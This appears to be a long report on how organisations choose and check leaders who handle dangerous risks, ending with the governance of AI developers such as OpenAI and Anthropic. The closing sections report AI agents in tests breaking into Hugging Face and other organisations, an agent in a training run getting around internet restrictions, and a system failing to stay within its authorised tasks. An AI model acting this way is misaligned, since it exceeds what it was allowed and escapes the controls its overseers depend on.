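From the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few accidents. These included aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe wrote that people in such organisations worry about small failures, resist simple explanations, stay in touch with daily operations, prepare to recover from mistakes, and defer to expertise.

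Attention to small failures means treating a minor fault as a possible sign of a larger problem. Weick and Sutcliffe describe a sailor on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The crew diverted airborne planes to bases on land until someone found the tool. The next day the sailor received a formal commendation. The commander had shown the whole crew that admitting a mistake was worth the disruption.

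Deference to expertise means that in an emergency the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, regardless of rank. The leader has to arrange this beforehand by finding out who understands each system and giving those people the authority to stop work. A company isn't deferring to expertise if an engineer who understands the system has to persuade three managers before anyone can halt a test.

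A humble leader might find both practices easier, since they require her to hear about mistakes and let juniors overrule her. But a proud commander can also follow a rule that lets any crew member stop a landing. Experts can also be wrong, as the crew of the Deepwater Horizon were about the pressure. Resisting simple explanations would have been more useful there than deferring to the most experienced person.

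Researchers chose these organisations because they had good records, which is the same weakness that critics found in *Good to Great*. Scott Sagan showed in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that a good record can mislead. The American military had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, but Sagan found a long series of close calls in the archives. He concluded that luck had played a part, and that parts of the military had tended to hide or explain away their mistakes instead of learning from them.

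### How much data a direct test would need

Counting disasters would seem the obvious way to find out which leaders are safest, but there are too few to count. Suppose that organisations with one type of leader have a 1 per cent chance of a major accident each year, and those with another type have a 2 per cent chance. The number of organisation-years a researcher needs in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

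Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accident rates. The figure 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02:

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The researcher would have to follow about 115 organisations in each group for twenty years. She could expect roughly 23 accidents in one group and 46 in the other. If the rates were a tenth as high, at 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, she would need about 23,500 organisation-years in each group.

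Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that she knows which type each leader is. If a fifth of the leaders in each group belonged in the other, the rates she observed would be 1.2 and 1.8 per cent, and she would need about 6,400 organisation-years per group. She would need even more if the same faults persisted at an organisation from year to year, because twenty years of data from one company would then provide less information than one year from each of twenty companies.

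A single leader's record is almost useless for this purpose. The chance of ten years without a major accident is about 90 per cent at the lower rate and 82 per cent at the higher one. If a board first thought the two rates equally likely for its company, ten years without a major accident would make it only about 53 per cent confident that the lower rate applied.

### Near misses and the handling of warnings

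Near misses are much more common, so researchers can learn from them sooner. If there were 100 near misses for every accident, the two groups above would average one and two near misses a year. When such events occur independently, the variance of a yearly count is about equal to its average, and the calculation becomes:

n = 7.84 × (1 + 2) / (2 − 1)² ≈ 24

Twenty-four organisation-years would then be enough, instead of 2,300. But this works only if near misses have the same causes as accidents and both groups report near misses equally often. The second condition is hard to meet. Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of medication errors on hospital wards found that wards with better-rated nurse managers recorded more errors. She concluded that their nurses were more willing to report mistakes. Someone using those records to choose the safest manager could have picked the wrong one.

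People also disagree about what a near miss means. If a plane lands safely with only one working sensor, an engineer may think it came close to disaster, while her manager takes the safe landing as proof that one sensor is enough. In an experiment by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), people judged a manager whose space mission escaped failure by luck almost as favourably as a manager whose mission simply succeeded.

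The handling of warnings is closer to the definition of a sound risk decision, and researchers can test it by experiment. Macquarie University's *Why narcissistic bosses are bad for business* describes a study in which participants read about different kinds of chief executive and said how they would respond. Narcissistic behaviour weakened middle managers' sense of belonging and made them less willing to challenge the company's strategy. This is good evidence that such behaviour can silence people, but the participants were only imagining a boss, and challenging a strategy is not quite the same as reporting a danger.

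In another experiment, researchers asked managers in the medical device industry to make recall decisions. Today's Medical Developments reports that some seemed reluctant to recall a product until they clearly understood the cause of the defect, because waiting can reduce the cost to the company. Patients would keep using the device in the meantime. The leader with the odd test results would make a similar mistake if she released her system because nobody had yet explained the results.

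These substitutes still miss dangers that nobody has noticed. They can also make a leader look more dependable than she is, because most warnings are easy to act on, for example by replacing a worn cable or repeating a test. A leader might respond well to a hundred such warnings and still ignore the one that would require her to cancel a product.

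## How are leaders chosen, and can bad risks be screened out?

A board usually has to appoint a chief executive before seeing how she handles a serious warning. It judges candidates mostly by their past results, their references and how they come across in a few meetings. Those meetings favour outgoing, confident people, who don't necessarily lead better. Structured interviews and tests work somewhat better than first impressions, but no existing method can identify a dangerous candidate with much certainty.

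### Who gets picked

Leader emergence, which means being seen as a leader or chosen as one, is different from leading well. *Personality and leadership* (Judge, Bono and colleagues, 2002) combined 222 correlations between leadership in either sense and the five broad traits that most personality psychologists use. Extraversion had the highest correlation, at 0.31, followed by conscientiousness at 0.28 and openness to experience at 0.24. Neuroticism, a tendency to worry and get upset, had a correlation of −0.24. Agreeableness, which includes kindness and cooperation, had only a weak correlation, at 0.08.

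People may choose extraverts as leaders because they fit the usual idea of a leader as dominant, sociable and self-assured. Jacquart and Antonakis explained the appeal of charisma in a similar way. Extraversion is also one of the easiest traits to notice. An engineer who speaks ten times in a meeting gives her colleagues more chances to see her as a leader than one who spends the meeting checking a calculation. In *Testing the babble hypothesis* (2020), Neil MacLaren and colleagues found that people who talked for longer in small groups were more likely to be seen as leaders, even after accounting for intelligence and personality.

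Narcissists also fit this idea of a leader. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) pooled earlier studies and separated emerging as a leader from being an effective one. It corrected the correlations below for random measurement error.

| What the researchers compared with narcissism | Samples | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence as a leader | 18 | 0.16 |
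| Emergence, judged after less than a week's acquaintance | 13 | 0.18 |
| Emergence, judged after a week or more | 5 | 0.09 |
| Effectiveness, leaving out leaders' own ratings | 32 | 0.03 |
| Effectiveness, rated by supervisors | 19 | 0.04 |
| Effectiveness, rated by subordinates | 10 | 0.12 |
| Effectiveness, rated by the leaders themselves | 11 | 0.29 |

Narcissists were somewhat more likely to emerge as leaders, but on average they led no better than other people, although they thought they did. They were less likely to emerge as leaders after a week than at first. That drop could be due to chance, but it fits a 1998 study by Delroy Paulhus of groups that met repeatedly over several weeks. Members described the narcissists among them as confident and entertaining after the first meeting, but as hostile and arrogant by the end. A board that meets an outside candidate three times may see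 only the good first impression. Training may not help much either. In one group exercise for managers, narcissists still stood out as leaders to observers with at least 20 hours of training.

Narcissists seem to get picked because they are outgoing. Narcissism had a correlation of 0.55 with extraversion, which in turn had a correlation of 0.33 with emergence. In a regression that includes both traits, the effect left for narcissism is:

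(0.16 − 0.55 × 0.33) / (1 − 0.55²) = −0.03

A narcissist was no more likely to emerge as a leader than an equally extraverted person who wasn't narcissistic. So a board can end up with narcissistic leaders because it likes outgoing people, even if it doesn't like arrogance.

A correlation of 0.16 is small, but it can have a larger effect at the extremes. Suppose that narcissism and "seeming like a leader" both follow bell curves with this correlation, and a company promotes the tenth of its managers who seem most like leaders. Those promoted will be only about 0.3 standard deviations more narcissistic than the average manager. But the most narcissistic 1 per cent of managers will make up nearly 2 per cent of those promoted, and further rounds of promotion could raise their share again.

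These results are only indirect evidence about boards. Most of the emergence samples were undergraduates, and most of the effectiveness measures were opinions of ordinary managers. However, six samples used archival measures like those in research on chief executives, such as the size of a photograph. In those samples, the average correlation with effectiveness was zero.

Grijalva and colleagues also looked for a curve like the one found for charisma. Across six groups of employees, supervisors gave the best ratings to those with moderate narcissism. The researchers suggest that mild narcissism shows up mainly as self-confidence, while exploitative or grandiose behaviour appears only at higher levels. But the curve explained only about 0.4 per cent of the variance in ratings and was statistically significant in just two of the six groups. The data came from the company that sells the questionnaire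 and employed one of the researchers. This evidence is too weak to justify a board seeking out a moderately narcissistic leader or rejecting everyone who shows a trace of the trait.

### What employers look for

The interviews by the consulting firm ghSMART, described earlier, let researchers compare the people employers hired with the people who later succeeded. *Which CEO Characteristics and Abilities Matter?* (Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen, 2012) studied 316 candidates for chief executive at companies involved in private equity deals. The candidates' grades from the interviewers differed in two main ways. Some candidates had higher grades on nearly everything, which the researchers interpreted as general ability. Candidates also differed in whether they were better at dealing with people (such as listening, teamwork and openness to criticism) or at execution (such as speed, persistence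 and efficiency).

According to Kaplan and colleagues, investors were more likely to hire candidates with strong teamwork or execution skills, but success depended more on execution. This link was clearer in buyouts, where investors take over an established company, than at start-ups funded by venture capital. In both settings, the better team players tended to do worse.

This seems to count against humble leaders, but success here meant that investors were satisfied or had sold their stake on good terms. Aggressiveness was one of the characteristics that predicted success in buyouts, and under ghSMART's guidelines a candidate gets a low grade for it if she takes a wait-and-see attitude and moves slowly to minimise risk. The leader with the odd test results could therefore lose marks for delaying her release, even if she had good reasons. Kaplan and colleagues also could not rule out that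 forceful leaders did better because they were hired by companies that suited them.

The candidates' grades gave little assurance that they would heed warnings. On a scale from 1 to 4, they averaged 3.6 for both integrity and work ethic, but 2.3 for openness to criticism and 2.2 for attention to detail.

The assessments may also have had little influence on who got the job. Of the 171 candidates who were already running the company, 159 kept their jobs. For 85 per cent of the companies, ghSMART assessed only one candidate, so investors often had no other candidate's grades for comparison.

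*Are CEOs Different?* (Kaplan and Sorensen, 2021) extended the research to 2,603 assessments of candidates for various senior jobs. Compared with candidates for finance chief, candidates for chief executive had more general ability, were more charismatic and less analytical, and were more concerned with strategy than with details. Employers tended to hire the candidates with more general ability and better interpersonal skills.

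An earlier version of the paper, Kaplan and Sorensen (2017), also followed people whom ghSMART had assessed for other jobs. Those graded as more able, charismatic, strategic and focused on execution were more likely to become chief executives later, including at companies that had never used ghSMART. The results also suggest that analytical people who enjoy details are less likely to become chief executives, so a board that wants someone who will read the test reports may find few such people on its shortlist.

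Employers' preferences can change, though. *Have CEOs Changed?* (Decressin, Kaplan and Sorensen, 2024) examined 4,939 assessments and found that chief executives hired after the 2008 financial crisis were less charismatic, more analytical and more attentive to detail than those hired before it. Their interpersonal skills were no better, even though other researchers had found that employers increasingly asked for social skills in job descriptions. A board's stated preferences may therefore be a poor guide to whom it will hire. Only about 5 per cent of the companies in the study were public, so the trend may not hold for large listed firms.

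### How well selection methods work

The validity of a selection method is the correlation between candidates' scores and their later performance. For many years the standard estimates came from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Paul Sackett and colleagues published lower estimates in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022).

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
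|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.19 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers by the same rules. An unstructured interview is more like an ordinary conversation, so charm may count for more. Schmidt and Hunter estimated that reference checks have a correlation of 0.26 with job performance.

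The two sets of estimates differ mainly because they correct differently for restricted range. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected, especially in studies of existing employees who had not been selected using the test being studied. In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that the range can still be quite restricted in such studies. The dispute matters most for ability tests. In both sets of estimates, structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones.

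By the formula given earlier, a board comparing two candidates would pick the better one about 64 per cent of the time if its method had a validity of 0.42, and about 56 per cent if the validity were 0.19.

These estimates may not hold for chief executives, because they come mostly from more ordinary jobs, where supervisors rate people they have watched work. No supervisor watches a chief executive day to day, and her results depend heavily on luck and on other people. Supervisors' ratings also mostly reflect usual performance, whereas a chief executive might make one decision in ten years that matters more than all the others.

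### Faking

Candidates may tailor their answers to get hired, but Kaplan and colleagues cite research that found faking reduced the accuracy of job performance predictions surprisingly little. In one study, researchers told military personnel to misrepresent themselves on a personality test, and this had little effect on how well the test predicted their performance.

A test can work well for most people and still favour the one person who cheats. Suppose twenty candidates take a test that measures suitability perfectly, except that one of them, chosen at random, fakes her answers and raises her score by two standard deviations. Across many such groups, scores would still correlate with real suitability at about 0.92. Yet the faker would come top about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if she had answered honestly. Boards hire from the top of the list, so they are more exposed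 to faking than the overall correlation suggests.

Asking for specific examples, as ghSMART does, works better if the interviewer then checks them with people who were there. Asking "Are you open to criticism?" tells the interviewer little, because almost every candidate will say yes. A better question is when an employee last changed the candidate's mind about something expensive, and the interviewer can check the answer by calling that employee.

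### Choosing partly by lot

A board could also leave the final choice to chance. Joël Berger, Margit Osterloh and colleagues tested this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (2020). Some leaders won their position through competition, some were chosen by lottery, and some were chosen by a lottery among the best performers. Overconfident people showed less hubris as leaders when they were chosen by lottery from the best performers than when they won through competition alone.

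A likely reason is that someone who wins a competition can take it as proof of her superiority, while someone picked by lottery knows that the other finalists could just as easily have got the job. But the participants led only briefly and for small stakes. A real chief executive might forget the lottery after a few years of power and praise.

A lottery would also ignore any useful information the board has about the finalists. On average, the highest scorer of three finalists scores about 0.85 standard deviations above the group's mean. If scores have a correlation of 0.42 with performance, choosing that person instead of drawing lots raises expected performance by 0.42 × 0.85, or about 0.36 standard deviations. With unstructured interviews, which have a correlation of 0.19, the gain is only about 0.16. A lottery therefore sacrifices the least expected performance when the board is bad at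 telling its finalists apart.

Choosing at random from a biased shortlist does not remove the bias either. If every candidate on the list is a narcissist, the leader will be one too. Drawing leaders at random from the whole population would avoid that problem, but it would put many people in charge who couldn't do the job.

### Screening for malevolence

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, proposed keeping people with very high dark tetrad traits, whom they call malevolent, out of powerful positions, including head of government and chief executive. They treat the traits as a matter of degree, so someone who flatters her boss or enjoys a rival's embarrassment would not count as malevolent.

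In "Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors", David Althaus and Tobias Baumann use Hitler, Stalin and Mao as their main examples. They are particularly worried about malevolent people gaining control of very advanced technology. They argue that a malevolent leader of a project to build powerful AI would be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions.

Althaus and Baumann call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader risks, such as war or reckless decisions in a crisis, "fairly weak". They also acknowledge that historians may notice dark traits in leaders who did great harm and overlook the same traits in leaders who did good, a form of the halo effect. Evidence about dictators may also not apply to chief executives, whom a board can dismiss. Still, we don't need precise statistics to justify keeping sadists out of powerful jobs, but identifying them is harder.

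Most existing measures are questionnaires or interviews, and an intelligent liar can give the right answers. A widely used psychopathy checklist gives points for impulsiveness as well as callousness. Althaus and Baumann think callous people with good self-control are probably the most dangerous, because they can plan ahead and are less likely to end up in prison or treatment. Researchers know least about these people because much psychopathy research has studied prisoners.

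Later work has improved the questionnaires without solving this problem. In *Measuring the dark core of personality* (2020), Morten Moshagen, Ingo Zettler and Benjamin Hilbig introduced questionnaires that measure what the dark traits have in common, roughly a willingness to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense. These are useful for research with anonymous volunteers, who have little to gain by lying, but ambitious candidates have a strong incentive to lie.

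Althaus and Baumann therefore want researchers to develop measures that candidates cannot easily manipulate. Reports from former colleagues are harder to fake than a questionnaire, but a charming candidate may have fooled her colleagues too. Brain scans might one day reveal pleasure at another person's pain. But to develop such a test, researchers would need scans of people they already knew to be malevolent, mostly people who had been caught.

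The proposal has other problems. A government could use the test to label its opponents psychopaths, and directors could do the same to a chief executive they wanted to remove. Screening would also penalise people for traits they cannot change, even if they had never harmed anyone. A false result could ruin a career if it leaked. If investigators looked at medical records, ambitious people might avoid psychiatric help. Companies may not want such a test, because some dark traits could help a leader negotiate or win over the public.

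Althaus and Baumann reply that people accept more intrusion when the stakes are high. Before someone receives a top-secret security clearance, for example, American investigators may interview her former spouses and neighbours and review her psychiatric records. Many people consider this reasonable for someone who will handle state secrets, though it would be outrageous for an ordinary office job. But security checks look for specific things a person has done or hidden, which are easier to verify than malevolence.

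### What a failed test would mean

Dangerous candidates are presumably rare, which makes any screening test less reliable than it sounds. Suppose that 5 per cent of candidates are dangerous, and that a test flags 70 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the others. These figures are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. With them, about 73 per cent of the candidates flagged would not be dangerous.

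Of 1,000 candidates, 50 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 35 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 950 harmless candidates. The chance that a flagged candidate is really dangerous would therefore be:

35 / (35 + 95) = 27 per cent

Nearly three-quarters of the people who failed the test would be harmless, so a board that treated failure as proof that someone was dangerous would usually be wrong.

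The same test could still help a board that had plenty of good candidates. Of the 870 people it would clear, 15 would be dangerous, or about 1.7 per cent instead of 5. By choosing only from that group, the board would cut its risk of choosing a dangerous leader by about two-thirds, but it would also pass over 95 harmless people. Whether that is fair depends partly on what happens to them, since quietly losing one job to another good candidate is much less serious than being publicly labelled dangerous.

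A board could also treat a failed check as a reason to investigate further. If a second check were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, about 72 per cent of the people who failed both would be dangerous. In practice the errors would probably overlap, since a charming candidate might fool both an interviewer and a former colleague.

Evasion could remove most of the test's benefit. If dangerous candidates learned to beat the test and it caught only 20 per cent of them, 40 of the 895 people it cleared would be dangerous. That is about 4.5 per cent, only slightly lower than with no test. Harmless people would fail as often as before, because they would not know they needed to cheat.

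### Checking a candidate's record

Bank regulators already vet senior managers, but they look mainly at record and conduct. Since 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required British banks to get regulators' approval before appointing people to the most senior jobs. The regulators consider a candidate's honesty, reputation, competence and personal finances. The bank must request references covering the previous six years and review at least once a year whether the manager is still fit for the job.

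The European Central Bank makes similar checks on directors of the largest banks in the euro area. It also considers conflicts of interest, whether a director has enough time, and whether the board as a whole has the knowledge it needs. Directors who understand technology could therefore make up for a colleague who doesn't, which a test of a single candidate would not show.

These checks are fairer than a malevolence test because a candidate can answer a specific allegation. If a former employer says she hid losses from auditors, she can produce emails showing that she disclosed them, but she has no comparable way to prove that she isn't callous. Annual reviews can also catch bad conduct that begins after she takes the job.

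But a check like this can only catch past misconduct that someone recorded. A former employer may write a bland reference to avoid a lawsuit, or let someone resign quietly before an investigation is over. Britain had an earlier version of these fitness checks before the 2008 crisis, and approved executives still ran several banks that taxpayers later had to rescue.

The overconfident bankers described earlier might well have passed too, because sincerely believing that bad loans are safe is not misconduct. A leader who had taken the original gamble every year for ten years without a disaster would also have a clean record.

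## How have AI developers chosen and judged their leaders?

No hiring committee put the heads of the leading AI developers through interviews and checks like these or compared them with outside candidates. Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic, Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at xAI each helped found the organisation they run or the one it grew out of. It is therefore more practical to ask who can remove them.

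### Controlling founders, and one with a boss

Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each, and Meta's yearly statements to shareholders show that he holds more than half of all votes. Meta's board could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then vote the directors out. Alexandr Wang, whom Zuckerberg recruited in 2025 to run Meta's main AI laboratory, has much less protection because Zuckerberg can replace him at any time.

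Musk's position is about as secure as Zuckerberg's. He founded xAI in 2023, and his rocket company SpaceX bought it early in 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling shares to the public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, but Musk kept most of the votes.

Hassabis is the only one of the five with a boss. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and in 2023 Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, merged it with Google's other main AI group and put Hassabis in charge. By then Pichai and his colleagues had had nine years to watch him, so he is closer to a filtered leader than the others. Pichai can replace Hassabis, and Alphabet's board can replace Pichai, although Google's founders still hold most of Alphabet's shareholder votes.

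Hassabis had expected scientists and world leaders to govern the laboratory that developed modern AI, according to *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), which summarises a book by the journalist Kevin Roose. He thought the public would see the technology only once the big problems were solved.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Its founders also gave outsiders a say in who sits on the board. Since 2023 the company has had a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the directors. Anthropic designed the trust so that trustees would have no financial interest in the company. Existing trustees choose new ones after consulting Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard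 astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported the latest appointment in October.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was set up to choose one of the company's five directors at first and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public in November, describes two special shares. The trust holds one, which generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold the other through a separate company. Their share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share gives its holder any of Anthropic's profits.

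Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that Anthropic's trust chooses four of the company's seven directors, but according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, it elects only three directly. Shareholders elect another three, which in practice means that the founders do. The trust nominates the seventh, but it can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

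NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust would have to go through the board to dismiss Amodei as chief executive. Dismissal would take four of the board's seven votes, so the trust's three directors would need one more. Even if Amodei, who is also a director, didn't vote, the three would be only half of the remaining six. The seventh director could therefore decide the matter, and the founders have a say in who that is.

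The other founders might also be able to replace Amodei. Each founder has one vote on how to use the founders' special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board, have two of the seven votes. If a simple majority is enough, four of the other five founders could use the share to elect directors who would replace him.

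The trust did not have a working majority on the board just before the company went public. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October, one of the trust's four board seats was still empty after a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

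All seven co-founders, together with a majority of shareholders' votes, can also dissolve the trust, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could unite against the trustees in a dispute over, for example, whether to delay a new system for more tests. Employees held about $232 billion in shares when the company went public, so they could lose a lot from a long delay.

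*Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that an anonymous former employee told The Verge the trust has no meaningful power. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, made the narrower criticism that the trustees have no authority over daily decisions. The former employee's claim seems too strong, since the trust can remove some directors and Anthropic has to notify it before certain major steps, such as transferring a very capable model to someone else. But nobody has yet seen the trust oppose the founders over an expensive decision.

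### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. The nonprofit board controlled the organisation and had six members, who were Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders. The outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, owned no shares in OpenAI.

On 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving. The board had concluded that he was "not consistently candid" with it and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job, but it gave no examples. Brockman, who was not one of the four directors behind the decision, lost his position as chair.

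The board first put Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, in charge. By Monday it had replaced her with Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming platform Twitch, and Altman was set to join Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer. According to TRT World's *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO*, most of the 770 staff signed a letter suggesting they would follow him unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. On Wednesday OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat.

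The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the dismissal last. OpenAI depended on employees who could leave and on computers that Microsoft supplied, so the board risked running a company with hardly any staff. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were expecting to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

The OpenAI board's silence probably made things worse, because employees had to choose between Sam Altman, whom they knew, and four directors who wouldn't explain what he had done. The employees' loyalty to Altman is not good evidence that the directors were wrong, since employees may have admired him, feared for the value of their shares or wanted the company to survive.

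### Later evidence about the dismissal

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. The lawyers found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. They concluded that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also found that worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the dismissal. The directors who oversaw the review had joined the board as part of the deal to bring Altman back.

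Toner gave examples in a podcast interview that May. She said that Altman had released ChatGPT without telling the board beforehand, had not told it that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Bret Taylor, the new chair, replied that the review had not traced the dismissal to safety concerns and that nearly all the staff had wanted Altman back. Both accounts could be right, because directors who think their chief executive has misled them about safety procedures may dismiss him because they no longer trust him, even if they know of nothing wrong with the product.

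In October 2025, Sutskever confirmed in testimony for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo to the outside directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He also said that most of the screenshots in it came from Murati and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. The memo is better evidence than a rumour because it is a document with a known author, but much of its content was second-hand.

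Other allegations came from unnamed people. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarises an April article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. People close to Altman had privately questioned whether he could be trusted. The reporters also described memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Amodei, as a collection of "alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some OpenAI directors had seen the memos as proof that Altman could not be trusted. Sutskever and Amodei now run rival companies, so they have a reason to want OpenAI to do badly, but they wrote the memos while they still worked with Altman.

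In a blog post a few days later, Altman called the article incendiary. He wrote that he was not proud of his tendency to avoid conflict, which had caused pain at OpenAI, or of how he had handled his dispute with the earlier board.

None of this shows how well Altman weighs the danger of releasing a system. Toner's claim about safety procedures is the most relevant, because directors can't judge a risk if they have the wrong information about it. Her claim is also much easier to check than a general verdict on his honesty, because it concerns something specific that he told the board, and emails and minutes could confirm or disprove it.

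### The OpenAI Foundation and Paul Christiano

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 under conditions set by Delaware's attorney general. A nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation now oversees OpenAI Group, the company that trains and sells the AI systems. Only the foundation can appoint or remove the company's directors. On safety and security matters, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

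The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also make OpenAI hold back a system that the company's own rules would allow it to release. This power may be easier to use than dismissal, because staff have much less reason to revolt over another month of tests than over the firing of their chief executive.

However, the foundation is less independent than its powers suggest. When the new structure began, nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The company has since added finance executives to its board to prepare for a possible share sale, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*.

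In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano as a director. He thinks the industry is not doing enough to avoid a catastrophe. From 2017 to 2021 he worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop a method of training AI systems from people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, and advised the American government's AI standards centre. TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports that he sits on the safety committee and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote in them.

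Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. Together these figures imply a risk of about 6 per cent in each of the second and third years:

1 − √(0.85 / 0.96) ≈ 0.06

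Christiano described the numbers as a rough statement of his beliefs, not the output of a precise model. He also wrote that joining OpenAI did not mean he endorsed its safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

His appointment makes it more likely that someone will object when the committee discusses a release. But the committee may not agree with him, and he may not hear about every problem because, like the directors in 2023, he depends partly on what OpenAI's staff and managers tell him.

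### Pauses and releases at OpenAI

Altman's company received a serious warning in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*) that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

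Six days later OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first system it had rated "Critical" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI first gave access to a limited set of organisations, and the public version refuses advanced requests about hacking. OpenAI therefore did not treat its highest danger rating as a reason to withhold the system altogether. The rating alone doesn't show whether the restrictions were enough.

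Another warning came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI responded by stopping the run, then pausing other training and testing of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer when agents probed American government websites. OpenAI later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it often had to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed similar standards.

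On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next system, GPT-6.1 Astra. The system had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. This is the closest public example to the case of the leader with the odd test results, because the warning came from a test of an unreleased system and the company gave up revenue by waiting.

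It is still hard to credit the decision to Altman's character. The reports don't establish who argued for a delay, how large the company thought the danger was, or whether he favoured waiting from the start. A senator had also put OpenAI under pressure by opening an investigation into the Hugging Face attack earlier that month, so a chief executive who cared only about the company's reputation might have made the same choice.

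### Anthropic and Meta

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its formal commitment to pause development when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. It had previously promised to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *The end of voluntary pauses*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, reported that Anthropic would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

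One argument for the change is that the world might be no safer if Anthropic stopped while a less careful company caught up. But AI developers will often lack a significant lead when competition is fierce, which is also when they are most tempted to cut corners. The new condition could therefore excuse Anthropic from pausing when a promise to pause would matter most.

Six months later Anthropic paused some work anyway. On 31 August it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Here, too, the company slowed down after something had gone wrong. A month before the announcement, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, which had been going on since April.

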